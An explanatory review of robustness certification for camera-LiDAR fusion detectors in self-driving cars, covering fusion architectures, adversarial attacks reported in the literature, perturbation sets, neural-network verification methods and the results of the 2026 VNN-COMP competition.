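# Certifying the robustness of multi-sensor fusion systems that cannot be verified directly

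## Camera and LiDAR fusion, and the guarantee one would want for it

A multi-sensor fusion system combines data from two or more sensors into one description of the surroundings. Self-driving vehicles usually combine a camera with a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. The system usually outputs a list of three-dimensional boxes, one around each car, pedestrian or other object. The vehicle's other software uses this list to plan steering and braking, so a missing box can lead to a collision. Certifying the system's robustness means proving that no disturbance within stated limits can make it miss an object or put a box in the wrong place. Current tools cannot prove this for fusion systems of practical size by analysing the neural network itself. Researchers instead wrap the finished system in a procedure that adds random noise to its inputs, and certify the wrapped system.

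### From pixels and laser points to boxes

A camera produces a dense grid of coloured pixels that is rich in texture but contains no distances. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures the light that returns. Each return gives one point, with three coordinates and a reflectance value for how strongly the surface reflected the light. Together these points form the point cloud, which has no order and no fixed length. It gets sparser with distance, so a distant car may be only a handful of points. Pang, Morris and Radha (2020) point out in *CLOCs* that even the people who drew the ground-truth boxes for KITTI, a standard collection of recorded road scenes, used images and point clouds together.

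A fusion system takes an image $x$ and a point cloud $p$ and computes a list of detections. Each detection has a class label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a box described by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for width, height and length, and one for the heading. The system first generates far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Non-maximum suppression then deletes candidates that overlap a higher-scoring one, and the remaining candidates count as detections if their confidence exceeds a threshold.

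### Where the two streams meet

Fusion designs differ mainly in how early they join the two kinds of data. CLOCs joins them late, after an ordinary image detector has proposed 2D boxes and an ordinary LiDAR detector has proposed 3D boxes. Neither detector needs retraining. Both output their candidates before non-maximum suppression and with very low score thresholds, because a candidate that scores poorly with one sensor may have good support from the other. CLOCs projects each 3D candidate into the image and pairs it with every 2D candidate it overlaps. For each pair, it records the overlap, the two confidence scores, and the distance of the 3D candidate from the LiDAR. SECOND, a common LiDAR detector, outputs 70,400 candidates per frame, so the table of possible pairs is enormous, but almost all of it is empty. A small four-layer network processes only the filled cells, and the highest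 result among a 3D candidate's pairs becomes its new score. 3D candidates that overlap no 2D candidate stay in the table with a placeholder value, so an object that the image detector missed can still be detected.

CLOCs can therefore raise or lower the score of a box from the LiDAR detector, but it cannot move the box or draw a new one. Rescoring alone raised SECOND's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 72.55 to 78.45 per cent on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty. *CLOCs-R* (2026) builds on the design by adding radar for long-range detection.

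*MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) combines camera and LiDAR data near the input. It builds on VoxelNet, a LiDAR detector that divides space into small cells, or voxels, and summarises the points in each as a vector of features. The voxels in MVX-Net measure 20 by 20 by 40 centimetres. The paper gives two ways of adding image features. PointFusion uses the sensors' calibration data to find where each LiDAR point falls in the image. A pre-trained image network supplies 512 feature values for that spot, and further layers compress them to 16, which are added to the point's own seven values before voxel encoding. VoxelFusion adds image features one step later. It projects each occupied voxel onto a patch of the image, pools the features there and appends them to the voxel's vector. PointFusion was slightly more accurate, with an average precision of 73.3 per cent on moderate KITTI cars,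 against 72.2 for VoxelFusion and 65.7 for the LiDAR-only baseline, but VoxelFusion needs less memory and can extend to voxels that no laser pulse reached. In both variants, one network computes the box and its score from the mixed features, so a changed pixel can shift the box as well as its score.

FocalsConv uses the image deeper inside the network. Most of a scanned street is empty air, so 3D detectors save work with sparse convolutions, which compute only where there are data. An ordinary sparse convolution spreads the features of every occupied voxel to all its neighbours, which increases the amount of data and blurs objects into the background. A "submanifold" convolution avoids this by writing output only to voxels that are already occupied, but it cuts off the flow of features between disconnected parts of an object. In *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection*,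 Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) let the network choose where features spread. An extra layer predicts an importance value for each of the 27 cells in and around an occupied voxel, and an important voxel spreads its features only to cells whose value passes a threshold. The network adds image features before the importance prediction and again at the outputs of important voxels. The image therefore influences which cells exist in the next layer, and this causes problems for direct verifiers.

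### A second sensor is no guarantee

Fusion is appealing partly because if one sensor fails or is tampered with, the other should still be right. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that assumption with a single physical object. Changing an object's shape alters both the laser points and the pixels, so they optimised small shifts in the surfaces of 3D models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, at most 2 centimetres along each axis. The targets were perception models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, in four camera–LiDAR combinations whose internals the researchers knew fully. They rendered each object 7 metres ahead of the vehicle in 100 KITTI scenes where the models always detected the unaltered version. A trial succeeded only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object, so no rule for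 combining their outputs could have detected it. Both models missed the cone and the bench in all 100 scenes, and the toy car in 91 to 97. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 of 100 scenes, which suggests that trials with random disturbances reveal little about the worst one.

The physical evidence is more limited but consistent with this. A LiDAR on a real car detected a 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. The team then lost access to the car and tested both sensors together on a miniature road, where the camera and LiDAR both missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

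Apollo and Autoware.AI join the finished outputs of separate models by fixed rules. Most newer detectors mix features from both sensors inside one network, and an attacker can target these through one sensor alone. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, altered only the camera image, with coloured patches, and left the LiDAR data intact. They tested six fusion detectors on scenes from nuScenes, another driving dataset. A patch on a target object reduced the object's average confidence from 0.728 to 0.156, while the system still detected everything else as before. Patches on the road surface made two detectors, both named BEVFusion, much less accurate across the whole scene (mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other), but the remaining four were barely affected. In a partly physical test with photographs of a real patch,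 pedestrians' scores dropped from 0.672 to 0.217. These results are a difficulty for the redundancy argument, because LiDAR-only detectors are much better at the task than camera-only ones, and the intact LiDAR data still did not make up for the corrupted image.

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacks newer fusion detectors that also use nine or ten earlier LiDAR sweeps. The earlier sweeps hold extra evidence of the object, which could make an attack harder, but the altered traffic cone stays in one place in the simulated world and so appears consistently in every sweep. Among placements where the detector gave the ordinary cone a confidence of at least 0.3, the altered cone scored below 0.3 in 80.72 per cent of cases for BEVFusion and in all cases for DeepInteraction. The team tested the cone only digitally and left fabrication to future work.

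An attacker does not need to know the model's internals either. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) used only the final boxes and scores to guide a generator of pedestrian-like figures. The fusion detector MambaFusion missed the resulting figure in 96 per cent of trials, the camera-only detector YOLOv10x in 68 per cent, and both together in 64 per cent. BEVFusion missed the same figures, without further adjustment, in 98.7 per cent. These rates should be read with caution, because MambaFusion missed a fifth of the generated pedestrians before any optimisation, and the trials covered only 50 frames from ten scenes.

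Replacing the LiDAR with a radar does not remove the weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that motion blur, the mildest camera disturbance it tested, reduced object detection by about 20 per cent. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and vehicles, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the challenges the field has overlooked.

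### The guarantee as a formula

Take one car driving directly ahead. One would like to know that the system keeps detecting it, and keeps its box roughly in place, whatever happens to the inputs within some limits. Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT*, the first certification framework for fusion systems, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, turn this wish into two properties. Let the perturbation set $\Delta(x,p)$ contain all the changed pairs of image and point cloud against which the guarantee is meant to hold. Let $s(x',p')$ be the confidence that the system gives the car on a changed input, $B(x',p')$ the box it draws, and $B^{*}$ the true box. The detection property is

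$$s(x',p') \ge 0.8 \quad \text{for every } (x',p') \in \Delta(x,p),$$

and the IoU property is

$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(B(x',p'),\,B^{*}\big) = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B \cap B^{*})}{\mathrm{Vol}(B \cup B^{*})} \ge 0.5 \quad \text{for every } (x',p') \in \Delta(x,p).$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If the car moves or turns, the true box does too.

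A certificate is a proof that, for one given input, the output keeps a stated property over the whole perturbation set. Each frame needs its own certificate, so researchers report a certified rate, the share of test scenes for which they could certify the property.

An IoU threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose on position and tighter on size. A box 4 metres long can slide forward by 1.3 metres and still reach 0.5. A box with the right centre and heading that is a fifth too small in width, height and length reaches only 0.51, because the errors multiply.

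The two properties are separate claims, because a system can be highly confident that there is a car and still put it in the wrong place. Neither property rules out phantom boxes elsewhere in the scene. The 0.8 threshold is also a convention. Cui and colleagues count a cone as detected at 0.3 or above, so a success rate from an attack paper is not directly comparable with a certified rate from *COMMIT*.

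### What may change

Everything in the formula hangs on the perturbation set. Three kinds are in use, and they describe quite different worries.

A distance budget limits how far the input may move. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write the general form as a ball around the original input, $\{\tilde{x} : \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert \le \epsilon\}$, where the double bars stand for some measure of distance, often the Euclidean one. For a fusion system there is a budget for each sensor:

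$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon_x \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert p' - p \rVert_2 \le \epsilon_p .$$

A distance bound suits small changes spread over the whole input, such as sensor noise or an invisible manipulation of every pixel. For LiDAR, it covers points that shift slightly but not points that appear or disappear, because distance can't be measured to a missing point.

A count limits how many pixels or points may change, but not by how much. This fits a sticker on a bumper, which completely alters a small number of pixels, and laser interference with a LiDAR. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark built on Waymo driving data, simulates the points that such interference injects and removes, with limits in line with what the hardware can do, and includes camera–LiDAR fusion detectors among its targets. Counts are the less common measure in research on images. Four of the roughly fifty attack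 methods in Yan and Yin's table use one.

A limit on Euclidean distance and a limit on the number of changed pixels allow different sets of perturbations, and neither set contains the other. Consider a colour image of 64 by 87 pixels, the size used in the *COMMIT* experiments, with values from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 0.01, as a faint haze might, changes all 5,568 pixels but gives a Euclidean distance of only 1.3. Turning 100 black pixels white, as a small sticker might, changes under 2 per cent of the image but gives a distance of 17.3. A distance limit of 2 would allow the haze and exclude the sticker, while a limit of 100 changed pixels would do the reverse.

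A range of a physical parameter describes a change in the world instead of a change in the data. Researchers call such a change a semantic transformation. Let the car ahead turn by an angle $z$ of up to 30 degrees either way, and let $T_x$ and $T_p$ be the functions that return the image and the point cloud that the sensors would then record. The perturbation set is

$$\Delta(x,p) = \{\, (T_x(x,z),\, T_p(p,z)) : -30^\circ \le z \le 30^\circ \,\}.$$

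A single number determines every pixel in the camera image and every point in the LiDAR point cloud. As that number varies, the resulting inputs form a curve in the space of all possible inputs. The curve extends far from the original input, so a distance bound large enough to contain it would also include many meaningless inputs.

The turning car is a good running example because it happens in ordinary traffic, without any attacker. Huang and colleagues chose 30 degrees because a car changing lanes usually turns by less. They built 62 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, with the car ahead in three colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians around it. In a companion set of 62 scenes, the car keeps its heading and its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres, as it might when somebody brakes. All the detectors tested still worked reliably at 10 metres, but their performance had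 collapsed at 15.

Rotating the car is enough to make all three fusion designs fail, although each satisfied both properties on every undisturbed scene. Huang and colleagues searched the 60-degree range in steps of 0.01 degrees. For both CLOCs and MVX-Net, confidence fell below 0.8 at some angle in 60 of the 62 scenes. FocalsConv kept its confidence in 61 scenes, so it would have passed a test of detection alone in nearly every scene, but in all 62 its box fell short of an IoU of 0.5 at some angle.

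### Two budgets do not make one ball

One problem with drawing a single ball around the concatenated image and point cloud is that the two have different units. Pixel values measure brightness and point coordinates measure distance in metres, so using one radius for both sets an arbitrary ratio between changes in brightness and changes in position. If the LiDAR data were recorded in centimetres, the same radius would describe a different set.

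Even with sensible units, a single ball around the combined input is the wrong shape. Suppose the image may move by a distance of 5 and the point cloud by 0.5 metres, both at once. The most distant permitted input then lies at $\sqrt{5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 5.02$ from the original. A ball of that radius covers every permitted input, but it also lets an attacker leave the image unchanged and move one LiDAR point by about 5 metres, roughly ten times the intended limit. The largest ball that contains only permitted inputs has a radius of 0.5, which restricts the image to a tenth of its intended limit. Huang and colleagues conclude that camera and LiDAR need different amounts of noise in a smoothing procedure.

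Separate guarantees for the two sensors also do not imply a joint guarantee. Cui and colleagues measured how much their altered cone lowers the detector's confidence when only one sensor records the alteration. The table gives the average confidence for the cone.

| Sensor that records the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
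| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Suppose confidence must stay above 0.2. On average, BEVFusion meets this requirement when either the camera image or the LiDAR data is altered, but fails when both are. DeepInteraction fails when only the camera image is altered. The weaker sensor depends on the design, and altering both inputs is worse than altering either alone, so a useful certificate has to let both change at the same time.

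A rotation range avoids most of this because a single angle determines the change in both sensors' inputs and keeps them consistent. This assumes that the two data streams are synchronised. Cui and colleagues mention attacks that disturb this synchronisation, and a camera image and LiDAR scan recorded at different moments lie outside the rotation set, however small the rotation.

### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

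The detection property is a statement about a minimum. Write

$$m = \min_{(x',p') \in \Delta(x,p)} s(x',p')$$

for the lowest confidence anywhere in the perturbation set. The property holds exactly when $m \ge 0.8$. An attack tries out particular inputs, and the lowest confidence it finds can only be equal to $m$ or above it. If it finds 0.4, the property is false and the matter is settled. If the worst it finds is 0.85, the true minimum may still be 0.85, or 0.4 at an input that the attack never reached. A certificate approaches from below. It establishes some number $L$ with $L \le m$, and once $L$ reaches 0.8, no attack within the set can succeed, whether or not anyone has invented it yet.

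A low success rate can reflect a weak attack as easily as a robust detector, as a comparison by Cui and colleagues shows. They re-implemented the 2021 attack of Cao and colleagues and tested it on BEVFusion, where it succeeded in 3.01 per cent of placements. An engineer who had only that attack would have concluded that BEVFusion resists such objects about 97 per cent of the time. The new attack reached 80.72 per cent on the same detector. Some of the difference arises because the new attack can also change colours, but it still reached 60.24 per cent when it changed only shape. The re-implementation may also have weakened the older attack, because it had to find one shape for all placements. Huang and colleagues cite several defences for fusion systems that likewise looked sound until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

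A fine search over a physical parameter comes closer to a proof but is still not one. Testing every hundredth of a degree between −30 and 30 degrees covers about 6,000 angles but leaves the angles between them unchecked. Covering those requires a bound on how much the output can change between neighboring tested angles.

A certificate covers only one input, one perturbation set and one property, so a proof about a turning car does not apply to a car with a sticker on its bumper. Certificates that rely on random sampling also hold only with a stated level of confidence, which is 95 per cent in *COMMIT*. And $L$ may lie so far below $m$ that the proof fails even though the system is robust. Huang and colleagues' attack and certified results differ widely for the camera-only detector MonoCon, run inside their noise procedure. With the car turning by up to 10 degrees, the search found no violation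 of the IoU property in 51 of the 62 scenes, but the certificate covered none of them, so the number of robust scenes is between 0 and 51.

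## How direct verification works and how far it had come by 2026

A certificate requires a number $L$ that is provably no greater than $m$, the lowest confidence over the perturbation set. Direct verification computes $L$ from the network's weights and operations. The leading tools combine two techniques. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on what each neuron can output over the whole perturbation set. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose to decide the property. An example with one input and two neurons shows both techniques.

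### Bounding a network with two neurons

The commonest kind of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Take the network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

and suppose its output must never exceed 1.5. By hand this is easy. For negative $x$ the second term is zero, so $f(x) = x+1$, which rises from 0 to 1. For positive $x$ the two terms differ by exactly 1. The true range is $[0, 1]$ and the property holds.

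Interval arithmetic, the form of bound propagation that needs the least computation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the first term lies in $[0,2]$ and the second in $[0,1]$. The computed range of the difference is therefore $[0-1,\,2-0]=[-1,2]$, three times as wide as the true range, $[0,1]$. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, ignoring that both contain the same $x$. An output of 2, for example, would require $x=1$ in the first term and $x \le 0$ in the second.

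For a whole layer $y = Wx + b$, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the interval rule as

$$\underline{y} = W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{y} = W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights, $W^{-}$ keeps only the negative ones, and lines below and above a letter mark lower and upper limits. A negative weight turns a high input into a low output, which is why the limits swap places.

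The error compounds with depth. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of a tighter method at some inner neurons of handwritten-digit classifiers. A two-layer network needed no substitution, and its output bounds matched the reference to within rounding. The bounds differed from the reference by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

The tighter method keeps $x$ in the formulas. It bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of by two numbers, and CROWN is the best-known family of such algorithms. The first neuron in the example is simple, since $x+1$ is never negative and ReLU therefore does nothing to it. The second neuron is undecided, meaning that its input can be negative or positive. For an undecided neuron with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, CROWN uses

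$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line may have any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example this becomes $\lambda x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$. Because $f$ subtracts this neuron, its upper line gives the lower bound on $f$:

$$f(x) \ge (x+1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) \ge 0.$$

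Its lower line gives the upper bound:

$$f(x) \le (x+1) - \lambda x = 1 + (1-\lambda)x \le 2 - \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the computed range is $[0,2]$. The lower limit is now exact, but the upper one is no better than before.

### Splitting into cases

We can split the input range at $x=0$, where the undecided neuron switches on. On the left half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=0$, so $f(x)=x+1$, which lies in $[0,1]$. On the right half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=x$, so $f(x)=x+1-x=1$. Together the halves give exactly $[0,1]$, which proves that the output stays below 1.5. The split works because linear bounds let the two copies of $x$ cancel, whereas plain intervals on the right half still give $[1,2]-[0,1]=[0,2]$.

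In this small network a better slope would have done the job without a split, since $\lambda=1$ gives an upper limit of $2-1=1$. An extension called α-CROWN treats every slope as an adjustable parameter and searches for good values by gradient ascent. That isn't always enough. Move both kinks by a half and the network becomes

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+\tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

The true range of $g$ over the same inputs is again $[0,1]$, but both neurons are now undecided, and even the best possible slopes give bounds of $[-\tfrac18, \tfrac98]$. To prove that $g$ never exceeds 1, a verifier has to split the problem into cases.

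Each undecided neuron is either on or off, so $k$ of them allow up to $2^k$ patterns. Within one pattern the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound exactly, but the maximum number of patterns grows exponentially, from 1,024 for 10 undecided neurons to over a billion for 30 and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Some patterns are impossible. In $g$, the first neuron cannot be off while the second is on, because $x$ would have to be both below $-\tfrac12$ and above $\tfrac12$, so three of the four patterns remain.

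Branch and bound tries to avoid checking every on/off pattern of the neurons separately. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks a neuron that could still be either on or off, creates a case for each state, and computes new bounds for both. Fixing one neuron often determines the state of others in later layers. Whenever the bounds prove the property for a case, the verifier can rule out every pattern in that case at once. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and returns that input.

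The remaining work depends on the size of the perturbation set as well as on the network, because a wider set leaves more neurons undecided. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch and bound on the six-layer digit classifier, with every pixel free to change by 0.05, the verifier processed 49,888 cases.

### What the hardness result implies

Better ways of choosing the splits are unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But a method that could always decide quickly whether a counterexample exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, the proof translates into a network the problem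 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Unless P equals NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks. Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are at least as hard to verify.

The theorem applies to ReLU networks as a class and doesn't determine how hard a particular network is to verify. A very large network needs only one pass of bound propagation if it has no undecided neurons over the perturbation set. Even networks built to be hard can be manageable at moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

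Katz and colleagues originally tested verification on properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 300-neuron networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the same test with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier can report that a property holds, return an input that violates it, or return "unknown". A complete verifier always reaches one of the first two results given unlimited time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" however long it runs. Bound propagation alone is incomplete, but adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks.

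When bounds are too loose to prove a property, the verifier answers "unknown", not "unsafe". In the example, intervals gave an upper limit of 2 for an output that must stay below 1.5. This shows only that the calculation could not rule out outputs between 1.5 and 2. No input produces such an output, and a verifier may answer "unsafe" only if it can find an input that does. Loose bounds can therefore leave a true property unproved, but they never lead to a false proof. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that over-approximation can fail on absurdly easy problems but works well in practice.

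When time is limited, a complete verifier can prove fewer properties than an incomplete one. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran an exact (complete) and an approximate (incomplete) version of their verifier on 20 ACAS Xu problems, with 15 minutes for each. The exact version proved 8, refuted 3 and ran out of time on 9. The approximate version proved 10, refuted 3 and answered "unknown" on 7, taking 0.7 seconds on average.

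Efficient branching, which splits a problem into smaller cases, helps verifiers prove more properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never branches. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner proved 1,982. Part of the gap is due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor (GPU).

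### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit tools and benchmarks, and the organisers run them on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2026 teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with a 16- or 24-gigabyte GPU. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the 24-gigabyte GPU. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. A benchmark with 200 problems therefore allows an average of less than two minutes per problem. An engineer certifying a vehicle would accept far longer run times, so a timeout in the competition doesn't mean that the tool couldn't find a proof with more time.

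A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The heavy penalty matters because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance. The organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, as in every year since 2021. It combines the linear bounds and adjustable slopes described above with branch and bound, and handles thousands of cases at once on the GPU. The "beta" refers to extra variables that build each on-or-off decision into the bound calculation, so the tool doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every case. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent) and gave one wrong answer.

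Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which mostly ran the model Opus 4.8.

These tools now accept a wide range of networks and are no longer limited to plain chains of layers. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks, transformers and general computation graphs, in which data may branch and merge. It handles sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions as well as ReLU. The competition's new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks.

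### What the tools could prove

The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on the benchmarks most similar to a perception system, listing proofs before counterexamples. The previous year's figures are from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
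| VGGNet-16, photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 + 1 of 18 | 18 + 0 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 + 29 of 200 | 127 + 33 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 + 0 of 200 | 123 + 0 of 200 |
| YOLO, object detector | reduced network | 8,112 | 61 + 0 of 72 | 66 + 0 of 72 |
| MetaRoom, camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 + 5 of 100 | 93 + 6 of 100 |
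| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 + 6 of 6 | 0 + 6 of 6 |

Year-on-year differences of a few solved problems mean little. The number of counterexamples changed on several benchmarks, so the problems were not all the same. The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100, where the share of problems solved rose from 65 to 80 per cent.

Size alone no longer rules out a proof. VGGNet-16, a standard image classifier, has 138 million parameters and takes full-size photographs as input, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 18 of its problems in both years. The colour images in the *COMMIT* experiments hold 16,704 values, about a ninth as many as VGGNet-16's inputs. However, the VGGNet-16 benchmark is small, and its perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image, so some of the proofs cover very little. The Collins Aerospace benchmark has by far the largest inputs, but all six of its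 properties are false, so it provides no evidence about proofs at that scale.

In the transformer benchmark, each colour value of a 32-by-32-pixel image may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The networks have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, they classify about 60 per cent of images correctly, and the benchmark's designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. Alpha-beta-CROWN still proved only 62 per cent of the properties within the 100-second limit, no improvement on the year before. The designers had removed images whose properties could be proved with simple linear bounds, along with nearly all of those for which an attack succeeded, so the share would be different on ordinary images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.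 This benchmark has almost no known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, which makes the 62 per cent figure safer to rely on.

The object detector is the closest match in the main track to the detection property of the previous section. It is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside, trained to resist attacks. It divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 845 in all. Its property requires that at least one box still detects the same object with sufficient confidence under every allowed perturbation. In the three problems that Tumlin and colleagues list, each colour value may change by up to 1/255. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 92 per cent of the properties in 2026, up from 85 per cent. The property applies to the network's raw output, before any suppression of overlapping boxes. It also constrains location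 less than an IoU requirement does, because any box can count as the detection.

In 2025, the verifier NNV was credited with solving 71 of the 72 detector problems and 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, more than the overall winner in both cases. These scores should be treated with caution because NNV's entry included a sampling mode with only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding errors, 19 of its 190 CIFAR-100 answers counted as wrong.

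Two benchmarks come close to the case of a car ahead that turns or changes its distance. MetaRoom uses dense point clouds of rooms to work out how an image changes as the camera moves or rotates slightly. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems in each year, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering a car's turn of up to 30 degrees either way in slices that narrow would take 120,000 proofs per scene. The benchmark's designers chose those limits, and given the high success rate, the tools could perhaps manage wider slices. A deeper difficulty is that the benchmark records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement and lets every pixel vary independently between them. This discards the fact that a single angle controls all the pixels, which is the same mistake as interval arithmetic in the two-neuron example.

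The cGAN benchmark combines two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the second estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats them as one network whose five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. It then checks that the estimate stays close to the given distance. The networks have up to 68 million parameters and some contain transformers, but the problems are tractable because there are so few inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 21 problems in 2025 and 20 of 21 in the 2026 version. However, a proof covers only the images the first network generates, which may differ from what a camera would record.

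Verification tools can run out of time even on networks trained to be provable. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional image classifiers with current methods for certified robustness and ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The images were small, and the properties covered changes of at most 8/255 per colour value. The verifier timed out on 5 per cent of the properties, and on 14 per cent for the worst network.

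The secondary track of the 2026 competition also included the "smart turn multimodal" benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. Both tools can therefore load and attack at least one multimodal network, but no tool in the competition proved that a property holds for such a network.

### New architectures and more memory

NNV3, which Vanderbilt University and the University of Texas at Dallas released in September 2026, extends direct verification to further kinds of data. It represents a set of possible inputs as a star set,

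$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the original input, each $v_i$ is one direction in which it may change, and the inequalities limit how far the changes $\alpha_i$ may go. The tool pushes this set through the network layer by layer. Because several neurons can depend on the same $\alpha_i$, a star set preserves the kind of link between terms that intervals lose. The method stays the same when $c$ is a video, a three-dimensional scan or a graph, so the developers could add these types by defining how each new layer transforms the set.

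The additions most relevant to LiDAR are graph networks and three-dimensional convolutions, which many detectors apply to voxel grids. Tumlin and colleagues present their small tests as demonstrations of feasibility. NNV3 proved 7 of 10 cases on a classifier of four-frame videos of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 3/255, in about 36 seconds each. The graph tests used a model of a power grid with 24 nodes.

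NNV3 can also let a network's weights vary, which covers the rounding that occurs when a manufacturer compresses the network to fit a vehicle's computer. When the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2 per cent, it proved that 69 of 100 digit images kept their class, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It doesn't yet support attention, so it can't verify transformers. For networks too large to analyse exactly, it has a separate sampling mode that gives a statistical guarantee.

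Memory also limits verification, because bound propagation normally keeps the network's weights and the coefficients of all the linear bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models to spread this load over two GPUs. The first, tensor parallelism, divides the calculation within each layer. On a very wide network, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, their version falls back on intervals at some inner neurons, which caused the loss of precision described earlier.

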